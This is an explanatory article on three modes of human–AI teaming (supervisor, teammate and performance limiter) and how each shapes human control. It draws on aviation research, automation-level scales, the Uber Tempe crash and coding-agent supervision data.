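# Supervisor, teammate and performance limiter: three modes of human–AI teaming and how each shapes control

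## What are the three modes of human–AI teaming, and what counts as control?

In human–AI teaming, one or more people and one or more AI systems coordinate on a shared task. It is a subject within human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the field's early evidence came from aviation, because pilots have shared the controls with autopilots for about a century. Someone has to settle how to divide the work between the person and the machine, and how to assign control authority, which is the power to decide which action goes ahead when the human and the AI differ.

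*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter in a 2022 US National Academies report on AI in military teams, describes three basic arrangements. People can supervise an AI that serves as their helper, collaborate with it as equal teammates, or work with an AI that acts as a limiter of human performance. The chapter credits this division to a 2017 paper by Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force. It covers all three modes in one sentence, so they need further explanation.

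In supervisor mode, the human sets goals, monitors the AI's work and intervenes when needed. In teammate mode, the human and the AI depend on each other and adjust to each other as they work. In limiter mode, the human acts, and the AI blocks, reduces or overrides actions that would cross a set boundary.

"Limiter of human performance" means that the AI limits the human. When a pilot has to approve every turn a drone makes, the human slows down the AI, which is ordinary supervision.

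On Monday, a pilot sits in a ground station and supervises a drone searching a valley. On Tuesday, she flies a fighter while an AI flies the aircraft beside her as her wingman. On Wednesday, she flies alone and dives too low, and a collision avoidance system takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up.

| | Monday: supervisor mode | Tuesday: teammate mode | Wednesday: limiter mode |
|---|---|---|---|
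| Who proposes? | The pilot sets the goal; the drone generates routes | Either one | The pilot |
| Who decides? | The drone, within the pilot's goal | Each for its own aircraft; the pilot for the pair | The pilot, until the aircraft reaches the boundary; then the system |
| Who acts? | The drone | Both | The pilot, then the system during the recovery |
| Who can veto? | The pilot | The pilot, on anything that affects the pair | The system; the pilot too, if the design includes an override |

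Tuesday is the least settled of the three. The committee's phrase is "equal teammates", yet the same chapter reports general agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons. The committee also rejects the idea that calling a person and an AI a team makes them equal in authority. So "equal" has to mean something weaker, roughly that neither can do the job without the other's part in it. (Whether "teammate" is the right word for such a machine is a quarrel of its own.)

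The power to stop the other passes from the pilot on Monday to the machine on Wednesday.

### Levels of automation and the loop

Two drones under the same supervisor can differ greatly in how much they do on their own. Engineers call this the level of automation, which is how much of a given function the machine performs, from none to all of it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the classic scale in 1978, with ten levels for a whole job. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces it. At level 5, the drone picks a new course but waits for the pilot to approve it. At level 6, it tells her in time to object and turns unless she does. At level 7, it turns and tells her afterwards. At level 10, it decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell her.

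The scale has not held up well. Sheridan himself later called it a rudimentary idea that he never meant as a guideline, and Tsamados and colleagues list further criticisms: thin empirical validation, and no account of moral responsibility or of levels that change during operation. A more basic problem is that a single number for the whole job doesn't show which part the machine has taken over.

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley's office produced, therefore breaks a task into four functions and asks about each one separately. Applied to the drone over the valley, they look like this:

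- Monitoring: the drone combines camera, radar and map data into a picture of the valley.
- Generating options: it works out three routes that would cover the ground before dark.
- Deciding: it selects one of them.
- Acting: it flies the route.

A designer can automate any of these four tasks and leave the rest to the pilot. If a drone does only the flying, the Air Force calls it implementation aiding. If the drone also ranks the routes but leaves the choice to her, it is decision aiding. If it does all four tasks while she sets the goal and can step in, it is under supervisory control. It is fully autonomous if she can neither guide it nor step in.

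The breakdown of functions matters because, according to the U.S. Air Force, people generally keep a better grasp of events when the machine gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or chooses among them.

The Air Force lists the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a performance limiter, as an example of full autonomy. The aircraft has a pilot, but the system has full autonomy over a single function, escaping an imminent crash, for as long as the escape takes. A mode describes a relation between a person and a machine over some function at some moment, so one flight can contain all three. The pilot might supervise her navigation computer and coordinate with an autonomous wingman while the collision avoidance system monitors her altitude.

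People outside the field more often hear control described in terms of "the loop". A human is in the loop when the machine cannot act until she decides, on the loop when it acts by itself but she can intervene, and out of the loop when she has no part in the action. *Designing by Degree*, a framework that uses an uncrewed naval vessel as its case study, assigns one of these labels to each of the eight levels on a NASA scale.

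The labels fit the three modes only roughly. Supervisor mode is mostly on the loop, and the Air Force uses "on-the-loop control" as another name for supervisory control. But if a drone needs permission to act, its supervisor is back in the loop. On Tuesday the pilot is in the loop for choices about the pair and on the loop, at most, for how the wingman handles its own aircraft. On Wednesday she is in the loop for the whole flight except the recovery, when she is out of it. Before the recovery, she flies while the machine is on the loop, monitoring her and ready to step in, which reverses the usual positions of human and machine.

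"Out of the loop" also has a second meaning. Human factors researchers use it for people who are officially on the loop but have only been monitoring, and so are slow to detect a problem and recover from it. This out-of-the-loop effect can occur even when a supervisor has every right to intervene.

### The five conditions for meaningful human control

A person may have the right to intervene but be unable to do so, which is why control requires more than control authority. Three ideas from human factors describe what else a person needs.

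Situation awareness is Endsley's term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The pilot on Monday perceives that the drone's fuel reads 30 per cent, understands that this is too little for the planned route home, and projects that the drone will come down in the valley in twenty minutes. A screen full of data guarantees only the first of these steps. Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to what the person can give, so a drone that is easy to watch on its own may be too much to watch with four others in the air. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the AI is on the case at hand. Matching trust to the case is the hard part. If a drone navigates well in clear weather and badly in fog, its average record is a poor guide to how much the pilot should trust it in either condition.

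A working group of the NATO alliance drew much of this together under the heading of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Boardman and Butcher, who wrote up the group's conclusions in 2019, describe it as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence an AI system for the best operational outcome. As the National Academies summarise them, they set five conditions. Here they are with Monday's pilot in mind:

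1. Freedom of choice. She can choose something other than what the drone has selected.
2. The ability to affect the system. Her choice changes what the drone does, which it will not if the radio link is down.
3. Time to engage with the system and alter its behaviour.
4. Sufficient understanding of the situation.
5. The ability to predict what the system will do and what effect the environment will have.

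A designer can write freedom of choice and a working override into a specification, but cannot guarantee time, understanding or prediction, which depend on the day, the person and the state of the task. A machine can therefore meet its specification and still fail in use. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands full control to its driver without warning in difficult motorway traffic. The driver has full authority but neither the time nor the awareness to use it, and she is likely to be blamed for a design fault.

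Each mode has difficulty with a different part of the test. A supervisor has choice and influence by definition, but someone who only watches may not understand enough when they need to act. With a wingman, prediction matters most, because the pilot plans her own moves around what she expects the other aircraft to do. The limiter has trouble with time almost by design, since one reason for letting a machine take over is that the human has no time left to decide. The Air Force wants a manual override even in such cases, which restores some freedom of choice but doesn't give the pilot more time to decide during a dive.

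Whether limiter mode fails as a form of human control depends on when control has to happen. Van Diggelen and colleagues separate real-time control, which a person exercises as the problem arises, from prior control, which people exercise beforehand through planning, orders and settings. Prior control gives people more time to think but poorer information than real-time control does. On this view, humans do control Wednesday's recovery, because they decided in advance how low is too low. The people who set that limit, and so hold prior control, were probably engineers and commanders rather than the pilot, who loses real-time control to their decision. US policy on autonomous weapons leans the same way. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which covers how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, but it does not require anyone to steer the weapon in real time.

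Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that prior control weakens as instructions become vaguer, because the machine then makes more of the decision. Their standard is that humans make every moral decision (any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy) and machines only carry such decisions out. A guided torpedo meets this standard because someone chose the target before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship is a less clear case, and so is an uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. They concede that nobody can draw the line precisely. A limiter that enforces a minimum altitude is close to the torpedo, but one ordered to prevent "unsafe flying" would leave more of the decision to the machine.

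The concept is still being developed. GovConExec (2026), a trade outlet, reported that NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a further study of it on 14 January 2026.

### Other ways of dividing the field

Other researchers divide the subject differently, and their schemes tend to leave out the limiter. Tsamados and colleagues recognise two approaches to human control, supervision and teaming. They argue that teaming better suits systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because people steer such systems through continual conversation and the systems behave too unpredictably for a fixed division of tasks. They prefer to treat control as something that humans and machines produce together rather than something a supervisor does to a tool. Their scheme has no place for limiter mode because they define operational control as what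 humans do to keep an AI system effective, safe and lawful, whereas in limiter mode the machine checks the human.

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) started from the experiments instead. They searched three databases for self-described human–AI teaming research, kept 53 experimental papers containing 54 studies, and sorted the studies by four features that psychologists use for human teams: how members' tasks depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how communication flows. Five of the resulting types had at least three studies each.

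The largest type, with 18 studies, is the AI Assistant, in which one AI makes a recommendation and one human then makes the final decision. Another 11 studies involve groups of three or more with separate roles and shared leadership, such as a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance flight with an AI navigator. In six studies, one human and one AI need each other to finish the job, and one of them, usually the human, is in charge. In the last two types, all members do the same work, as pairs (four studies) or as larger groups (three), for instance in the car-football game *Rocket League*. Across all the studies, the human manages others in 20 and the AI in two, while the AI advises in 32 and the human in four.

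None of the five types is a limiter. This is weak evidence about how common limiters are, because the search depended on the phrase "human-AI team", which an engineer writing about collision avoidance has no particular reason to use. It does mean that the experimental literature on teaming contains almost no evidence about the third mode, so that evidence has to come from aviation and other engineering fields.

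The AI Assistant also fits poorly into the three-way division, but for a different reason. It is a decision aid, which might label a photograph and leave the verdict to a person. Because the person makes the decision, the AI is not doing a job under supervision. It is hardly a teammate either, since Hughes and Habli point out that the human could finish the whole task alone, and they find it difficult to say how such an AI is more than a tool. It also doesn't limit anyone. The National Academies committee acknowledges decision aids right after naming the three modes, along with assistants, coaches, trainers and mediators.

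Most of these roles lack control authority. A coach that reviews Wednesday's flight and tells the pilot she dives too steeply may change how she flies on Thursday, but it cannot move the stick. An advisory role can still be close to a controlling one. The Air Force describes decision aids that point out flaws in a human's plan before anyone acts on it. Such an aid would become a limiter if it could also block the plan.

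The omission matters because decision aids are the largest single group in the survey, so much of what researchers know about "human–AI teams" concerns people who read a recommendation and then accept or reject it. Their position is very different from that of a pilot whose wingman has just turned left, and Hughes and Habli warn that findings from one type of team are unlikely to carry over to a type with a different structure.

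## How does a human control an AI system by supervising it?

Engineers first developed supervisory control to cope with delay. An operator on Earth who moves a robot arm in space sees the result late, so she has to make a small move, wait for the picture, and move again. In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale, proposed that the operator send a goal instead, and that a computer at the far end use its own sensors to reach it. This also helped where there was no delay, because a computer near the arm can react faster than a distant human when the arm is about to drop something.

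In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan describes a supervisor who sends the machine goals, constraints, contingency plans and orders. The machine reports what it has achieved and where it is having difficulty, and sends raw sensor data only on request. Monday's pilot is in the same position with her drone. Most of what she knows about the flight comes from the drone's reports, so their quality limits how well she can control it.

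### The supervisor's five jobs

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six things a supervisor does: plan, teach the machine, monitor it, discover when it fails or finishes, intervene, and learn from experience. A later version of the list has five because it includes discovery in monitoring.

The pilot first plans the search by deciding what it should achieve, which areas the drone must avoid and how much fuel it should keep in reserve. Sheridan suggested giving supervisors a simulator for this stage, so that they could try a command on a model before giving it to the real machine.

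She then has to teach the drone the plan by turning it into commands the drone can carry out. A mistake here is hard to catch later, because the drone will seem to be working perfectly while it follows the wrong command.

During the flight, she monitors the drone by dividing her attention among the displays, comparing the flight with the plan and looking for signs of failure or completion. If something is wrong, she has to diagnose the problem, which Sheridan counts as a separate job in *Automation*. She then intervenes by sending new instructions or flying the drone herself. Afterwards, she learns from the record. If the drone kept losing its radio link behind the same ridge, she routes the next search differently.

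The supervisor does these jobs at different rates. She monitors constantly, usually returns to teaching after she intervenes, and uses what she learns in the next round of planning. On an uneventful flight, she spends nearly all her time monitoring and may not intervene at all. Sheridan doubted that there could be a general rule for which parts of a task to keep manual, and thought designers would have to decide case by case.

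### From manual commands to goals

How much work the teaching takes depends on control granularity, the amount of detail a supervisor has to specify. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes four grades, which look like this for the search of the valley:

| | What the pilot enters | What she gains | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Every turn and change of height | Command of every detail and constant contact with the flight | Nearly all her attention |
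| Programmable control | Waypoints, heights, speeds and camera settings | Free hands while the drone flies the route | Time for setup, again whenever conditions change |
| Playbook control | A preset pattern such as "search a valley", with a few adjustments | A quick command whose general shape she already knows | Direct say over the details |
| Goal-based control | "Find the missing hikers before dark" | The least work per command | The choice of method, and a fixed route to check the flight against |

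Programmable control can save less effort than it seems to. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that someone has to set up the automation for each set of conditions, which is itself a substantial workload. Playbooks were a response to this. A play is a template for behaviour already known to work for some purpose. The supervisor can make the play more specific when she delegates, and the machine fills in the rest. The report cites experiments in which playbooks reduced workload, even in unpredictable conditions and in situations the plays did not fit.

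Coarser commands reduce situation awareness. The Air Force warns that people who queue a long sequence of tasks end up further out of the loop than people who take part at each step, and it advises designers to avoid long queues where they can. Goal-based control makes the problem worse. A pilot who has entered a waypoint can see that something is wrong if the drone turns away from it. If she has entered only a goal, an odd turn might be a fault or a clever shortcut, and she needs to know why the drone turned to tell which. In 2022, the committee still listed the effect of playbooks and goal-based control on situation awareness as an open research question.

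### Why monitoring weakens the ability to intervene

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argues that a supervisor who rarely has to act has a nearly impossible job. In her account, designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

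Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After monitoring an automated process for long enough, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. She will also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

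To take over, a supervisor also needs to know what the process is doing, and learning this takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A supervisor who has to act at once has only minimal information.

A human supervisor may not even be able to monitor an automatic system effectively. People cannot maintain effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

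She also argues that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person cannot check the decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgment was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why human judgment should settle which of the computer's decisions to accept. The alternative, which few buyers of automation want to pay for, is to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where that is less efficient.

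Some of her remedies are inexpensive. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Where shutting down is simple and costs little, the machine should do it automatically, but an aircraft in flight can't shut down. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training.

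In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) revisited the paper after a career at the US National Transportation Safety Board and found that the problems it described still appeared in accidents. He also cites an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel, relevant to the paper's central claim, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller.

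Mica Endsley described a more general version of this problem in 2017 and called it the automation conundrum. As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. A pilot whose drone goes wrong twice an hour stays alert, but after five hundred flights without a fault she has good reason to turn to other tasks. Her employer probably bought the drone to free her attention in this way.

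The result is the out-of-the-loop effect. The Air Force attributes it to three causes: displays that give too little feedback, the difficulty of watching for long periods, and the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. A better display addresses the first cause, but the third is harder to remove because it comes from the human not doing the task.

### What the experiments found

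Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in 1995 with a navigation task. Help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, ranged from none, through advice and decisions that needed the person's consent, to full automation. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, they took longer if they had been working under automation, and slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. People under full automation had seen the data but understood less well what it meant. This loss was smaller when people kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause, which suggests that giving a supervisor more data would not have helped much.

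A flight experiment, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), supports the same conclusion. Its participants worked manually, under partial automation or under full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots had more tracking error when flying manually than in either automated condition, but they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. The study recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot on grounds of performance alone.

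Single experiments like these use particular tasks and machines. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments to see how routine performance, performance after the automation failed, workload and situation awareness change as the degree of automation rises. They counted automation as higher when it took over later stages of a task, such as choosing and acting, or did more within a stage.

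As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall". The losses seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This fits the Air Force's view that machines harm situation awareness less when they gather information than when they make choices.

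The National Academies committee concludes that intermediate automation improves situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop effect.

### Are levels of automation a sound basis for this?

All these findings depend on ranking automation from less to more, and some researchers reject such rankings. In addition to the criticisms of Sheridan's scale already mentioned, its thin evidence and fixed levels, they object that such rankings treat people and machines as interchangeable. Handing a task to a machine changes what the person does. For example, a pilot who stops flying and starts monitoring has a different job and can fail at it in different ways.

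Endsley and David Kaber, another human factors researcher, replied in 2018. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that researchers can vary them and measure the effects on people, that levels can change during a task, and that designers have to decide who does what anyway. The committee, which Endsley chaired, says these replies refute the critics, which is a strong claim. They do address the charge that levels are fixed, and it is hard to see how a designer could avoid the choices they describe. It is less clear whether the measured effects carry over to real work.

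*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the trade-off model against Kaber's concerns about its use in design. One reason for concern is that individual experiments disagree. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, people recovered worse from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions, as the lumberjack effect would predict. But their situation awareness was higher when the machine chose among the options, which is the opposite of what the later meta-analysis would suggest.

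In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 studies by reasonable criteria, but doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, a power station differs in kind from a simple laboratory task because its behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can deduce in advance. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. In a 2020 paper, they looked for the trade-off in nuclear control-room simulations and did not find it.

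Several kinds of evidence, including accidents, indicate that people who only monitor automation are slow to recover when it fails. There is much less reason to think that a designer can predict how a trained crew will perform from a system's level on a scale of automation.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system and to take over if anything went wrong, which she could do at any time by braking or steering.

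The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 investigation found that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the history of her movement each time, so it failed to predict her path. When it registered an emergency, it waited one second before responding, a delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and relied on the operator to handle emergencies.

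The operator was looking at her phone. The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and they named her inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of risk, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The company could review recordings of its operators but rarely did.

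Five seconds is enough for a driver who is already watching the road, but very little for someone who has to look up, understand the scene and choose a response. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. Bainbridge's argument makes the lapse in Tempe less surprising, though it doesn't excuse it. Uber had the operator do a long, repetitive monitoring job alone, and its system gave her no useful warning. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

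### Supervising AI agents

Supervisor mode has since moved to office work. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a fault in software, editing the code and running the tests. Its user typically gives it a goal in a sentence or two, so people with no training as supervisors now routinely control AI by setting goals.

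Many coding agents can ask the user for permission before each significant action, but users tend to rely on this less as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a report by Anthropic on use of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with some 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

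Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in, and the rise in interruptions is some evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. But the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent, and users who interrupt often may still miss important errors, which a count of interruptions doesn't measure.

People still have plenty to do when agents work for longer. Help Net Security, a trade outlet, reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Supervisors therefore contributed to those successes. Nobody watches an agent continuously for eight hours, so when the supervisor comes back to it, she has to work out what has happened before deciding what to do, as a plant operator does. A long record of the agent's actions helps her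 do this only if she has time to read it.

A person supervising a software agent has one advantage over a safety driver, because she can often stop the agent, inspect its changes and undo them. She can't undo sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, so it makes sense to require her approval for irreversible actions even when she lets the agent take other actions without it.

### What Article 14 requires

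The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes some of this a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. In Saghafian and colleagues' summary, the overseer must have access to the system's capabilities and limitations, be able to detect and address problems, avoid over-relying on the system, and be able to stop or modify its operation. The oversight measures must match the risk and context. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

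The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

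### Applying the five conditions

Like anyone with a working stop button, the operator in Tempe met the first two of the NATO group's conditions for meaningful human control: freedom of choice and the ability to affect the system.

Enough time to intervene is harder to provide, and Article 14 sets no minimum. In Tempe, only a person who was already paying attention had enough time. Monday's drone pilot has more if her drone can circle safely while she thinks. The user of a coding agent may have as long as she likes if she stops it before it does something permanent. Designers can often give the supervisor more time by making the machine pause in a safe state, a variant of Bainbridge's automatic shutdown.

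How well a supervisor understands a problem depends on what she was doing before it started. Article 14 can require a provider to explain a system's limitations, but an explanation she read in training doesn't cover what the drone has been doing for the last twenty minutes. To understand that, she needs either some continuing part in the task or time to catch up.

Prediction is the weakest of the five under goal-based control, because the supervisor doesn't specify how the AI should reach the goal. A pilot who enters waypoints knows where the drone should be in ten minutes, but a pilot who asks it to find the hikers has to ask it where it is going and then judge whether the answer is a good one.

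## What changes when the AI works as a teammate?

On Monday, the pilot can look away from her drone for a minute and it will carry on with the search. On Tuesday, she has to fly her own aircraft around what the wingman does. If it turns left, it may move into the space she was about to enter, and if she climbs, its plan may no longer work. Researchers call this mutual reliance "interdependence", and it is central to how they define a team.

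The National Academies committee draws on research into human crews, which defines a team as two or more members who share a goal, have separate roles and depend on each other. A soldier's rifle, helmet and map are not team members. Her life may depend on them, but they have no tasks of their own and cannot adjust to hers. Soldiers who each report to an officer and each get an order back are not a team either, because none of them has to take account of what the others are doing. An AI that only carries out orders is not a team member for the same reason. To be one, it and the others must rely on each other's work, and it must have some freedom in how it does its own.

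Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric air taxis. They say a teammate must be able to scan and analyse its surroundings, decide what to do and learn from the result, which they judge takes more autonomy than current systems have. By that standard, few if any AI systems are teammates, although many machines already do work that a person has to coordinate with.

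### Designing for interdependence

Coactive design is a method for building machines that work jointly with people. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from capacity, which is everything a team member needs to do a job alone, including knowledge, skill, energy and time. A robot that can lift 50 pounds has a hard dependency if the load weighs 80, because it can't do the job without help. A dependency is soft if the member could do the job alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft dependencies often separate great teams from good ones.

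Help also creates new needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer lacks a way to navigate, but now has to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to plan for the relationship as well as for the two members' abilities, and coactive design gives them three requirements:

- Observability: each member can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what the other knows about the task.
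- Predictability: each member's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around.
- Directability: each member can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a timely piece of information.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already called for observability and directability, meaning that people can see what the machine is doing and redirect it. They included what the machine would do next under observability. Johnson and colleagues make predictability a separate requirement and apply all three requirements in both directions, so the machine also needs to observe and predict the person.

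The designer draws up an interdependence table to find out what a particular team needs. She lists the subtasks, considers each member in turn as the performer with the other as supporter, and colours each cell to show what that member can do in that role. For a performer, green means able to do the subtask alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means able to do only part of it, and red means unable. For a supporter, green means help that saves effort, yellow means help that improves reliability, orange means help the performer needs, and red means no useful help.

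Suppose Monday's drone now works with a rescuer on foot in the valley. With invented ratings, part of their table might look like this:

| Subtask | Drone performs | Rescuer supports | Rescuer performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the open slopes before dark | Green: can cover them all | Green: knows where walkers usually stray | Orange: can cover only some | Orange: has to cover the rest |
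| Recognise a person on the ground | Yellow: mistakes some rocks for people | Yellow: checks doubtful images | Yellow: misses people behind ridges | Yellow: shows the view from above |
| Give first aid | Red: has no means to | Red: can't change that | Green: can do it alone | Green: finds the quickest path to the hiker |

The table lists the options, and the designer chooses among them. Only the rescuer can give first aid, so that row leaves no choice. Recognition is more interesting because neither the rescuer nor the drone is fully reliable at it. If the designer automates it completely, the rescuer can't catch the drone's mistakes.

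Say she decides that the rescuer should check doubtful images. The rescuer then has to see each image and where the drone took it (observability), be able to count on the drone to send such images before it moves on (predictability), and be able to change where the drone flies next by answering (directability). Johnson and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a robot built by Terrence Fong sent its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

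Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. DARPA limited the data link to encourage autonomous robots, but the team accepted the penalty for using more data and kept the operator involved. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first automated the grasp with a recorded script, which failed repeatedly because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. They then let the operator preview, pause, change or skip each step. In the five competition runs of this task, half of the 50 scripts needed some intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered each time.

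They won with 52 points to the runners-up's 39. The win is weak evidence for the method, since the teams also differed in skill and in how well their robots walked. The scripts are better evidence, because the same team tried the same subtask with and without the operator taking part.

### The ten challenges

Coactive design builds on an earlier list of what a machine needs to be a good partner, which Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They began with how people coordinate. They argued that people who work together enter a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that she will not be following the usual rules.

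Their ten challenges fall roughly into three groups. The numbers are theirs, and the right-hand column applies each challenge to Tuesday's wingman.

| Group | Challenge | What the wingman would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 1. Basic Compact | Accept the shared goal and its role, and give notice if it can't do its part |
| | 7. Goal negotiation | Make a conflict between its goal and the pilot's known, and help settle it |
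| | 8. Collaborative planning | Treat the plan as provisional and open to her changes |
| | 10. Cost control | Keep down the time and effort that coordination takes |
| Understanding | 2. Adequate models | Keep track of what she intends and whether she is in difficulty |
| | 3. Predictability | Act as she expects, and anticipate her actions |
| | 6. Interpreting signals | Recognise what a pause or a change of pace means |
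| Showing and steering | 4. Directability | Change what it is doing when she tells it to |
| | 5. Revealing status and intentions | Make clear what it is doing and what it will do next |
| | 9. Attention management | Point her to what matters without flooding her with messages |

Some requirements of teamwork conflict with each other. An AI wingman that adapts to the pilot's habits understands her better, but she may find it harder to predict. Klein and colleagues expected people to hold back from adapting to a machine that keeps adapting to them. Managing teammates' attention is hard even for people. At an army exercise, Klein and colleagues watched a brigade commander phone a staff member to ask whether he had noticed a change on their shared display, because the display couldn't show who had seen it.

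"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" said in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact. It suggested that future agents might be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking instructions literally and with little ability to anticipate.

### The synthetic teammate

Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and their colleagues tested such a teammate in the 2010s. Two humans and an AI, which the researchers called a synthetic teammate, operated a remotely piloted aircraft as a crew. The AI piloted the aircraft and exchanged messages with the humans in a restricted form of English. The researchers examined how the crews communicated and coordinated, and how quickly they processed their targets.

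According to the National Academies committee, the AI could communicate but failed at coordination. A good crew member sends colleagues the information they need before they ask for it. The synthetic teammate did not anticipate what the humans would need, so they had to request it, and the crew's work on its targets fell behind. The humans also adapted to the AI's way of working, and coordination eventually broke down across the whole crew.

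This influence can also help. The same research found that a synthetic teammate could subtly coach the humans by modeling good coordination. This kind of coaching also improved teamwork in mock resuscitation exercises.

A later experiment had a more favourable result. In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people online to play a game in which teams of three send police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies around a city. There were ten teams of each type: all human, two humans with one AI, one human with two AIs, and all AI. Mixed teams scored higher than all-human teams, and all-AI teams scored highest. But people in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58 per cent lower than people in all-human teams did.

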